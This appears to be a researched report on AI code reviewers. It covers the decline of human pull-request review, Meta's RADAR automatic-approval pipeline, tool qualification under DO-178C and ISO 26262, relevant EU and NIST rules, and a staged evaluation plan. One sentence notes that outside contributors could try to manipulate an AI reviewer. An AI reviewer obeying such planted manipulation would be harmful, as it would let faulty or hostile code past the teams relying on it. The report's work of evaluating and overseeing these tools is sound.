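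| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The number of changes that no person reviewed also grew much faster than their share of all changes, because the total number of pull requests rose too. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 of the 100 to about 99 of the 310, a roughly ninefold increase.

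The overall delay fell mainly because more pull requests merged without human comments, not because the company reviewed faster. Among those that did receive human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. After merging AI-written code, developers opened a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so the extra bug fixes apparently came from developers being busier overall.

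The study estimates that AI use raised the total number of bug-fix pull requests per developer to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

### What flat reverts can't reveal

Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. If a customer complains about the day-30 bug after six months, a developer will probably correct the comparison and leave the rest of the function alone. That repair would not count as a revert or as a fix within seven days.

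The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays the same. If 2% of changes need reverting, 1,000 changes produce 20 failures and 3,100 produce 62. At this company, reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level even though the share of changes that were reverted fell.

The study may also have ended too soon. AI-written pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025, so their bugs had only a few months to appear. And if fewer people read the code, fewer may notice bugs that don't cause an obvious failure. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out a slower decline.

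The result also poses a problem for supporters of mandatory human review. If human reviewers had been preventing many of the failures that lead to reverts, a fall in coverage from 89% to 68% would probably have had a visible effect. Perhaps the changes the company stopped reviewing were mainly its safest ones, or the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

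### Approvals without comment

An approval without comment looks the same in the records whether the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong or clicked the button without reading it. At this company, the median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The more likely explanation is that reviewers were short of time, though more of the new changes may have been too simple to need a comment.

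Interviews at Microsoft support that explanation. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that many people rubber-stamp pull requests. In the survey, 47% said they fell short of their desired thoroughness more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% said less often.

Human review doesn't have to decline as AI use grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use had a human review, both in early 2024 and from late 2025 to mid-2026. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally.

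The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. The share of their changes reviewed by a human fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when Bodkin and colleagues looked only at repositories active throughout. The researchers defined this group by volume, not by AI use, so older kinds of automation may explain part of the decline.

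Human comments per line of code also fell by more than half, even on pull requests with no sign of AI. Bodkin and colleagues think this indicates reduced attention. But regular contributors' median output of code nearly tripled, so reviewers may be writing as many comments as before about much more code. Either way, each line probably gets less attention.

### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

Meta has tried to decide in advance which changes don't need a person. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that reviews changes and merges those it considers safe. Many come from RACER, an AI agent that carries out routine tasks from prepared instructions called runbooks. A RACER change goes through these steps:

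1. **Eligibility.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law and code that needs additional reviews. The runbook must also have a good record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents (failures in live services), few reverts, few human rejections and enough merged changes to judge by.
2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. A threshold of P20 means that only the safest 20% of changes qualify.
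3. **Model's verdict.** A language model reads the code and looks for safe signals, such as added logging or the removal of unused code, and for risks, such as logic errors and security holes. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
4. **Automated checks.** The change must pass fixed checks, such as automated builds and tests.
5. **Delay.** RADAR waits before it merges the change, and during that time anyone reviewing it can reject it. Adams and colleagues don't give the length of the delay.
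6. **Limits.** Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, so a faulty one can't flood the code base. Meta can also pause a source that causes an incident.

Other kinds of change follow different rules:

| Source of the change | Default risk threshold | Does a model read each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere | None | No; people approve the program once |
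| RACER runbook with an established safety record | P50 | Yes |
| Other RACER runbooks and AI tools | P20 | Yes |
| Person | P5 | Yes |

Human-written changes face the strictest threshold, perhaps because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly and builds up a record that Meta can check. The developer must also be on a team rota for handling problems. If the change passes, she can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. Passing a stricter set of checks can remove the need for that later review. She can always choose to wait for a human review before merging.

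Each organisation within Meta can replace these defaults with its own. One organisation in effect skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model's verdict.

In the refund function, RADAR could plausibly approve a change that only deletes the unused variable `window`, since removing unused code is one of its safe signals. A change from "less than 30" to "30 or less" affects who gets a refund, so it should normally go to a person. But RADAR could approve the deletion without anyone noticing the faulty comparison two lines below.

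### One fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. These figures show that automatic approval can work at this scale, but not that RADAR's review is safer than a person's.

RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause incidents in the first place. Take an invented company with a million changes, and suppose that automatic review has no effect on safety:

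| Changes | Number | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, reviewed automatically | 500,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Higher-risk, reviewed by people | 500,000 | 500 | 100 |

The incident rate under automatic review is one fiftieth of the rate under human review, even though the automatic reviewer hasn't prevented a single incident. It could even be doing harm. If people would have let through only five incidents among the low-risk changes, automatic review has doubled that number, and the ratio is still one fiftieth.

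Meta's risk score is good enough to separate groups of changes with very different incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one ((60/10) / (40/90)). RADAR also selects changes by their source, content and track record, which would widen the difference.

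The ratios also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. Human reviewers presumably checked many of these, so they may be partly responsible for the low rates.

Adams and colleagues did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and they acknowledge that their comparison is not causal. They add that the mix of eligible changes shifted during the rollout, that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident, and that developers may fix a fault without recording an incident. Meta's testing and gradual releases may also make the approach safer there than elsewhere.

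They are less cautious about relaxing a risk threshold from P25 to P50, which they say raised the number of automatic approvals without making the system less safe. RADAR now approves about 60% of eligible changes, but they don't give the earlier percentage or report incident rates separately for the periods before and after the threshold was relaxed. Their claim that RADAR cuts the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be right as worded, because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

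According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is unclear. This is useful evidence in RADAR's favour, but it relies on judgements made after the incidents.

A stronger test would take changes that RADAR is ready to approve and randomly send half of them to a person. Incidents are so rare that it would need to be enormous. At the invented rate of 2 per 100,000, the same calculation as for the trial of human reviewers gives the number of changes needed in each half to detect a doubling:

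n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00002 + 0.00004) / 0.00002² ≈ 1.2 million

Reverts are more common, so Meta could compare those much sooner. The reviewers' comments would also show which faults people catch that RADAR misses.

### Who answers for the code and who understands it

OWASP's argument holds when the approver has time to read the change, knows enough to judge it and can refuse it. The case for human approval is strongest where faults are hard to notice or undo, as with payments, access rights and data deletion, and where important requirements are unwritten. It is also strong where outsiders who submit code could try to manipulate an AI reviewer.

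Without those conditions, requiring a person to approve everything may produce more silent approvals and little extra safety. It can also be unfair. Bodkin and colleagues cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system she could not understand or control. But they cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and showed less automation bias. A named approver is therefore useful if the team gives her enough time to review the changes.

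StrongDM's argument holds when a team can describe the behaviour it wants, test it where the coding agent can't interfere, and quickly detect and undo a failure. An internal tool that produces charts might meet these conditions. A payment system usually won't, because some faults harm customers before anyone notices, and the team's test scenarios won't cover requirements it has forgotten.

Meta's approach falls between the two, since people approve kinds of change rather than every change. It relies on a long record, which small teams don't have. If a team has merged 100 changes of one kind without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the true incident rate is still about 3%, using the standard approximation of 3 divided by the number of changes. After 3,000 changes without an incident, the limit is 0.1%. A small team can still approve fixed, repetitive edits automatically, but it has little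 basis for trusting an AI reviewer with anything broader.

A team can remove human review and still hold someone responsible for the code. StrongDM still has people specify what the software should do and correct problems in the system as a whole, so it could make them responsible for the results. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this reverses the usual way of assigning responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it. Before allowing automatic approval, a team should at least name an owner for each kind of change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, practitioners wanted to know who would look after an AI-written change once it had been merged.

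An owner who doesn't understand the code will struggle to repair it, and the author may not be able to help. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% said that authors could not explain or justify a change at least half the time. One interviewee was reluctant to automate his reviews fully because they were his main way of following what was happening in the product. Adams and colleagues warn that automatic review may spread less knowledge among coworkers. They consider the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people typically review, but say this may change as RADAR takes on more.

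Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding by having an independent auditor choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, any release that depended on it would have to wait. The proposal is for companies that develop the most advanced AI, but an ordinary team could try a simpler version on a random sample of merged changes. If 5% of merged changes were ones nobody understood, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

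## What existing standards and laws require of checking tools

Long before AI reviewers existed, aircraft and car makers had to decide when a tool's result could replace a person's check. They use tool qualification, showing that a tool is fit for a particular use before its output counts as evidence that a product is safe. In *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, Cofer (2015) describes the purpose as ensuring that the tool provides at least as much confidence as the process it eliminates, reduces or automates. Qualification applies to one use in one project, so a tool's maker can't qualify it once for all customers.

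### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C is the main guidance for software that runs on aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion on tools. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises both as an acceptable way to meet its rules. A company may use another way if it ensures equivalent safety and EASA approves it.

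DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where it would be minor. (Level E has no effect on safety.) A company must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Three criteria then determine the tool qualification level, or TQL, with TQL-1 the strictest:

| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
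|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Could miss an error, and its result also justifies reducing or dropping a different check or a development step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks code against the company's coding standard falls under criterion 3 if the company relies on it only for that. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, gives an example of criterion 2: a company tests a model of the software and uses those tests to justify doing less checking of the code generated from the model.

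DO-178C treats tools under criterion 2 more strictly because of how it is meant to catch errors. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) describes a series of filters, one of which disappears when a tool's result justifies dropping another check. Suppose a code checker catches 60% of some kind of fault, and later tests catch 70% of the faults that get past it. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. If the company drops those tests because the checker found nothing, every fault the checker misses gets through, or 40% of the total.

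At TQL-5, the company must state what it needs the tool to do and test that the tool does it in the setting where its developers will use it. The company needs no evidence about how the maker built the tool. At TQL-4, somebody must also describe every function of the tool, give some detail of its architecture and verify that the tool matches the description. Pothon notes that if the maker can't supply this, the company can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but gets credit only for the check that the tool itself performs.

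### Cars: ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has a different method. itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* stresses that qualification is not a blanket requirement. The car maker first assesses the tool's impact (TI). TI1 means that there is no possibility of the tool introducing a safety-related error or failing to detect one, and TI2 covers every other case. It then assesses tool error detection (TD), its confidence that something will prevent or catch a malfunction of the tool. The two results give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

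| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tool confidence level 3 (TCL3) means the least confidence, not the most. Tools need qualification at TCL2 and TCL3 but not at TCL1. One accepted method is to validate the tool on test cases. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes doing this with an existing verification tool. It considered a subset of the possible cases sufficient because the aim was to show that the tool was accurate, not to cover every case.

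### One AI reviewer under both schemes

Suppose a company runs an AI reviewer on safety-related code. At first, a person reviews every change in full, and only her review counts as evidence. Later, a clean AI review replaces hers, while all the tests stay in place. The table also includes two further steps that a company might be tempted to take:

| How the company uses the reviewer | DO-178C | ISO 26262 |
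|---|---|---|
| As an adviser beside a full human review | No qualification | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification |
| In place of the human review | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TI2 and TD2 or TD3, so TCL2 or TCL3 |
| In place of the human review and some tests | Criterion 2: TQL-4 at levels A and B, TQL-5 at C and D | TI2 and probably TD3, so TCL3 |
| To edit the code, with nobody verifying the edits | Criterion 1: TQL-1 to TQL-4 | TI2 and TD2 or TD3, so TCL2 or TCL3 |

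The model is the same in every row. The last row matters because some reviewers, including Claude Code's review command, can apply their own fixes. Meta's RADAR, which merges some changes without human review, would belong in the second row or below if it were used on aircraft software.

The exemption for advisory tools is narrow. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two organisations that publish DO-178C, explains that independent verification of a checking tool's output must include confirming the activity that the tool replaces. A person who reads only an AI reviewer's comments can verify the problems it reported, but she has to review the code herself to check whether it missed any.

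The ISO column depends on a similar assumption, since TD1 is justified only if the human reviewer is very likely to notice what the AI reviewer missed. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers apparently found only a small share of the problems that ChatGPT's review had missed. A car maker with reviewers like that could not justify claiming TD1, even if a person signed off every change. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, likewise warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough.

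An AI reviewer that reports only likely bugs replaces at most part of the human review. The code checks that Cofer lists for level A include whether the code meets its detailed requirements, fits the software's architecture, follows the coding standard and can be traced back to a requirement. A person would still have to do the checks that the AI reviewer doesn't cover.

### Where language models fit badly

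In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) argues that AI tools produce probabilistic results, which do not really fit a qualification process built on predictability. Charrier, who works at the embedded software company Wind River, concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes.

Varying output makes testing harder. If an AI reviewer reports the day-30 bug in the refund function in 80% of runs, it will usually pass a single test for that bug but still miss it regularly in use. Repeating the test gives a better estimate of how often the reviewer catches that bug, but not other bugs. To show with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses less than 1% of a class of defects, a company would need about 300 independent cases without a miss.

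A tool shouldn't be ruled out only because its answers vary, since human reviewers vary too. Pothon's aim is a tool at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) treats statistical acceptance of AI output as legitimate, and as separate from checks that always give the same answer. Statistical acceptance requires a recurring kind of work, trusted correct answers and a fixed configuration.

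The provider of a hosted AI reviewer can change its model, instructions or search tools, sometimes without telling customers. Under EASA's 2017 guidance, a company that changes a qualified checking tool has to analyse the impact of the change and then reverify or requalify the tool, which is hard to do for a change it doesn't know about. Older kinds of tools have a similar problem. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that searches code for violations of stated properties, describes a conflict between frequent releases and DO-330's requirement that developers use the qualified version. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calls requalification lengthy and expensive. A company could avoid much of the cost for an AI reviewer by keeping its test cases and running them automatically on each version, but it would still need the provider to announce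 new versions.

The lack of a complete specification is probably the hardest obstacle. A linter's maker can promise that the linter reports every unused variable, but nobody can fully test a promise that an AI reviewer "finds important bugs". A company could make a narrower claim, for example that the reviewer reports any comparison that contradicts a limit stated in the function's description, and build test cases for it. This might be enough at TQL-5, where the company describes only the tool functions it relies on. At TQL-4, the description has to cover all of the tool's functions, and nobody can write that for a general-purpose language model.

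Engineers have found a way around a similar problem with complex proof tools. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) had such tools produce a proof that a small, simple program could check, and investigated qualifying only that program. An AI reviewer can similarly support a bug report with a failing test, but a review that finds no bugs comes with no such proof.

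Running a second AI reviewer does little to avoid the need for qualification either. Pothon writes that using two dissimilar tools mostly changes which qualification each one needs. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are correct. Tan cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

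### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

EASA's 2026 conference paper applies a familiar principle to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the degree of qualification it needs depends on the risk. The paper does not explain how to qualify a language model.

Most of the agency's other recent work concerns AI in aircraft and air traffic systems. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it published a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate piece of work for 2024 to 2027. A joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in October 2026, according to Tan.

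The most relevant text may be ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI and functional safety. BSI says it covers using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, and ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) points to a draft appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. One part of the specification was still a committee draft in April 2026. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that the earlier report of that name offers guidance without binding requirements. For cars, UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the standard's next edition would appear in 2027, with updates for machine learning. Today, a company that wants to replace human review of safety-related code therefore has to argue its case under rules written for other kinds of tools.

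### What applies to ordinary software

These schemes don't cover most software. The online shop has no duty to qualify the AI reviewer that reads its refund function, and the three general texts on software security and AI that a team is most likely to consult don't impose one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including regular security tests and reviews of their products, start on 11 December 2027. The Act does not require manufacturers to measure how many flaws an AI reviewer misses, although they remain responsible for their products' security whichever tools they use. If the reviewer is also a product covered by the Act, its maker's duties concern the reviewer's own security, not the share of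 flaws it finds.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It sets accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include code review. A code reviewer could become high-risk if an employer used its findings to judge developers, because the list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. The Act also has rules for companies that make general-purpose models, including a requirement to evaluate the most capable models for large-scale risks rather than for bugs missed in a pull request.

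The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is guidance, not law, though a customer can require it by contract. Version 1.1, from 2022, recommends that organisations decide whether people, tools or both should examine their code, and record and prioritise the problems found. It also recommends assessing the security of development tools. But a secure tool can still miss bugs, and the framework doesn't call for measuring how many.

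None of the three requires a company to measure an AI reviewer's precision or recall before using it or letting it replace a person.

### The objection from cost

A team that writes a shopping site could reasonably object that qualification is meant for aircraft. The team's mistakes are usually less serious and easier to undo, and its AI reviewer may change several times a year. If qualification took longer than the time between new models, the team would always be using an old one.

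Drone makers raised a similar complaint about DO-330, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software replied that the document looks more daunting than it is. Most tools are at TQL-5, which has 14 objectives compared with 76 at TQL-1. Many tools, including compilers (programs that turn source code into a form a computer can run), need no qualification because later tests check their output. This reply is fair for an aerospace company that already has certification staff, but less convincing for a team of five with no regulator to satisfy. Cofer himself sees a mismatch between the documents that qualification requires and the best ways to establish that a tool is sound.

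The cheap part to copy is the principle of matching the proof to the check that the tool replaces. For the shop, it might look like this:

| What the team stops doing | What it should show first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The comments are worth the time they take to read |
| Human review of changes to email templates | The AI reviewer catches the faults that people used to catch in those templates |
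| Running the test for day 30 | The AI reviewer reports that boundary error every time |

A high acceptance rate is enough evidence for the first row but almost irrelevant to the others. Replacing the test in the last row makes no sense, because it takes almost no resources to run and never misses the error. For the template row, comparing totals isn't enough. Suppose people caught 12 of 20 past faults and the AI reviewer catches 13, but only seven of those 13 are among the 12 that people caught. Five faults that people used to catch would now get through, and the higher total would hardly make up for it if one of them promised customers a refund that the shop doesn't offer. The staged tests proposed in the next section build on this fault-by-fault comparison.

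Tan tested his framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 of its fixed checks and went into the analysis. The calculated stresses were favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short of the standard set beforehand, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically. A software team can apply the same rule with little effort by sending a pull request to a person whenever the AI review crashes or runs out of time, rather than treating the absence of findings as a clean review.

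## A staged evaluation before release

Before releasing an AI reviewer, a team can collect evidence in six stages, starting with old code, where a mistake harms nobody, and ending with live work. No company seems to have published an evaluation with all six. The sequence combines methods that companies and researchers have used separately, and any pass mark without a named source is a proposal.

| Stage | What it measures | What would fail it |
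|---|---|---|
| Known defects and sound changes | How many defects the reviewer finds and how often it objects to sound code | It misses faults that the check it replaces would catch, or raises too many false alarms |
| Replay of past incidents | Whether its comments would have prevented real harm | Its comments on the worst incidents are no more useful than its comments on harmless changes |
| Shadow mode | Volume of comments, cost and breakdowns on live work | Unfinished reviews look clean, or there are more comments than people can read |
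| Randomised trial | What developers find, and how long they take | Developers find no more defects than without the tool, or take much longer |
| Gradual rollout | Effects on whole teams | Teams with the tool have more incidents than teams still waiting for it |
| Monitoring | Defects that escape after release | Escaped defects increase, or one reveals a fault that the team can't fix quickly |

### Known defects and sound changes

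Pereira and colleagues advise teams to test a reviewer against known defects before deployment. But every change in their benchmark contains a defect, so it can't measure how often a reviewer flags sound code. To measure that, a team needs a second set of changes, such as ones that have run for a year without a repair and that an engineer has reread.

Some code changes that appear correct will contain a bug that nobody has noticed. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a reviewer that flagged a harmless-looking one-line text change. The engineers assumed the reviewer was wrong, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Somebody should therefore check each apparent false alarm before counting it as one.

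Sound changes matter most for a merge gate, because they greatly outnumber defective ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious defect and the gate blocks 25 of them:

| Sound changes blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | about 10 | 72% |
| 2% | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| 5% | 25 | about 48 | 34% |
| 10% | 25 | 95 | 21% |

With the costs assumed earlier for a gate, a block is worthwhile only if it is at least 54% likely to be right. To meet that threshold, this gate can block no more than about 2% of sound changes. If the gate is also meant to replace a human check, the team should compare it with that check fault by fault, as in the email templates example.

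The team should also run every case several times, because results vary between runs. Suppose the reviewer finds 40 of 100 defects in every run, another 20 each with a 50% chance per run, and the other 40 never. It finds 50% of the defects in an average run, about 59% in at least one of five runs and about 41% in all five. Developers usually get one review per version of a change, so the average is the fairest figure to publish.

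Uber also repeats runs, but to check whether a comment was addressed. It runs its reviewer five times on the final version of a change and counts the comment as addressed if no run repeats it (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025, *uReview*). This works well for a problem that the reviewer reports in half of its runs, since all five would miss it only 3% of the time. If the reviewer reports the problem in only a fifth of its runs, all five would miss it 33% of the time, and Uber would count an unfixed problem as addressed.

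### How many cases are enough

For a detection rate p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The best systems in CR-Bench-v2 found about 33% of 174 known defects. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 174), or 7 percentage points, so the true rate on similar code is probably between 26% and 40%. A small team might collect 20 cases from its own history, which would widen the margin to about 21 points.

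It takes many more cases to show that a reviewer almost never misses something. If it misses 1% of defects, the probability of no miss in n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, this probability must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

The team therefore needs to test the reviewer on about 300 defects, and the reviewer has to catch them all. If it misses one, the team needs about 473 defects in total. No current reviewer is likely to pass this test for bugs in general, since Claude Opus 5 missed 28% of the bugs in CRBugBench. The test makes sense only for a narrow class of defects. The 300 cases must also differ from one another. Five runs on 60 defects don't count as 300 cases, and neither do 300 copies of the day-30 error with different variable names.

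### Replaying past incidents

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested Codex on reconstructions of pull requests that had contributed to past incidents. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the team ran Codex on each one as if it were part of the original review, then asked the engineers responsible for the incident whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. The engineers said yes in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined and more than for any other tool Datadog tried.

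The test measures actual harm, and human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so every success is something the tool would have added to their work. But the account doesn't include exact totals. A result of 11 out of 50 would be consistent with it, and would have a 95% interval of about 13% to 35%. The engineers also knew what had gone wrong, so a vague comment near the fault would look more useful to them than it would have at the time. OpenAI, which sells Codex, published the result without saying how many other comments the tool made.

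A team can correct for much of this by mixing in changes of similar size and age that caused no incident. Engineers who weren't involved would read the AI reviewer's comments on all the changes, without knowing which had caused incidents, and say which comments would have made them stop the merge. If they would have stopped the harmless changes as often as the harmful ones, the AI reviewer fails the test.

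DoorDash routinely tests changes to its AI reviewer's model and instructions on a small set of severe incidents and problems that earlier reviews missed, before developers see the changes (Yarger and Rogal, 2026, *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*). A team that keeps adjusting its reviewer to pass such a set will eventually learn little from the score, so it should hold back some incidents for a final check.

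### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the reviewer runs on live changes while the team hides its output from developers. Vijayvergiya and colleagues did something similar at Google, running AutoCommenter on complete past reviews and logging its comments without posting them. It commented on 6% of changed files, but 80% of the comments concerned lines that the author hadn't changed. Without those comments, the share of files with comments fell to 1.3%. The team then changed how the model generated its answers, which raised the share to 3.9%. A test that scored only the accuracy of individual comments would have missed the problem.

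Running a reviewer on live work in shadow mode can also reveal faults before anyone relies on its results. In an early version of DoorDash's reviewer, the same request to the model could repeat endlessly. A turn limit didn't stop it because the turn counter never advanced, and one stuck agent could use up 20 minutes of computing. Yarger and Rogal also describe a safeguard that prevents the tool from posting a clean review when its own analysis has found problems.

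Rewind, which backs up companies' data, ran a partial version of this stage for a reviewer that can approve low-risk changes. For a week, the reviewer posted verdicts in more than 400 repositories without affecting merges. The company required 90% agreement with human reviewers before letting the verdicts affect merges. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, reports about 99% agreement over that week and the next, counting only changes that the tool approved and a person also reviewed.

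Some people may have agreed with the tool because they could see its verdicts. Agreement can also be high because people approve most low-risk changes. If they approve 97 of every 100, a tool that approves everything will agree with them 97% of the time. The three rejected changes, and any approved change that later needed a repair, are much more informative.

Rewind merged about 40 pull requests a day, so a week was probably enough to measure cost and volume, but it was too short to learn much about escaped defects. If one change in 100 causes an incident, a week's changes would cause only two or three, and some might not be discovered for months. During a longer period in shadow mode, a named engineer should read the most severe findings, because ignoring a real security hole for the sake of the test would be irresponsible. The team can record which findings she revealed and exclude those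 changes from the comparison.

### A randomised trial with developers

Google and Meta both ran trials during developers' ordinary work. In July 2023, Google gave AutoCommenter to about half of its developers, chosen at random, after checking that the two groups had similar experience and used similar programming languages. It found no significant change in the length of reviews, the time people actively spent on them or the number of rounds, but coding became slightly faster.

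Meta withdrew its AI-written fixes after the first trial, in which they slowed reviews by 5.5%. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* reports that in the second trial, with the fixes collapsed for reviewers, changes spent 0.42% longer in review and reviewers spent 1.24% longer looking at them. Neither increase was statistically significant.

Meta's second result doesn't rule out a slowdown almost as large as the first. The reported p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −4% to +5% for time in review and −4% to +7% for time spent looking. Before the trial, a team should decide how much delay it would accept, for example 3%, and pass the tool only if the whole interval lies below that.

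Neither company counted the defects that people caught. The defect-detection trial proposed earlier would count them, but it requires about 400 reviews in each condition. That is too many for a small team, which would have to wait for a larger company to publish such a trial.

### A rollout with a comparison group

Google's AutoCommenter team first tested the tool on themselves, then opened it to about 3,000 volunteers in July 2022. Within days, volunteers filed many complaints about its comments on Python imports. The recommended practice had changed earlier that year, but the training data still contained the old rule. Google waited until users rated 80% of comments useful before starting a trial with half of its developers, and released the tool to everyone in October 2023. Uber introduced uReview one team or one assistant at a time, using measurements and user reports to decide at each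 step whether to continue.

A gradual release limits the damage a tool can do, but measuring what the tool changed requires a comparison group. Atlassian tried its reviewer in two teams and then a wider group before releasing it to the whole company. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that received comments from the tool with others in the same repositories. The median time to completion was 31% shorter for those with the tool's comments, at 14.35 hours compared with 20.73. People also wrote 36% fewer comments on the pull requests where the tool had commented.

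Whether the tool comments on a change depends on the change itself, so the two groups probably differed from the start. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues therefore also compared the 52 weeks before the company-wide release with the 24 weeks after it and again found significant reductions. This comparison avoids the differences between the two groups, but anything else that changed at Atlassian around the same time could have contributed. They interpret the fall in human comments as a lighter workload, but without a count of escaped defects, nobody can rule out that people were checking less carefully.

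*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes the opposite result at the appliance maker Beko, which used a reviewer based on GPT-4. According to RDEL's *How do AI code reviews impact engineering teams?*, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although developers implemented 73.8% of the automated comments. Some projects became faster and others slower. Because neither company assigned the tool at random, their results are weak evidence of which effect another team should expect.

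*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) uses GitHub's introduction of its Copilot reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment, on the grounds that the timing had little to do with conditions in any one project. It covers only Python projects that were still active a year later, so it leaves out any whose maintainers gave up in the meantime, a serious omission in a study of the burden on maintainers.

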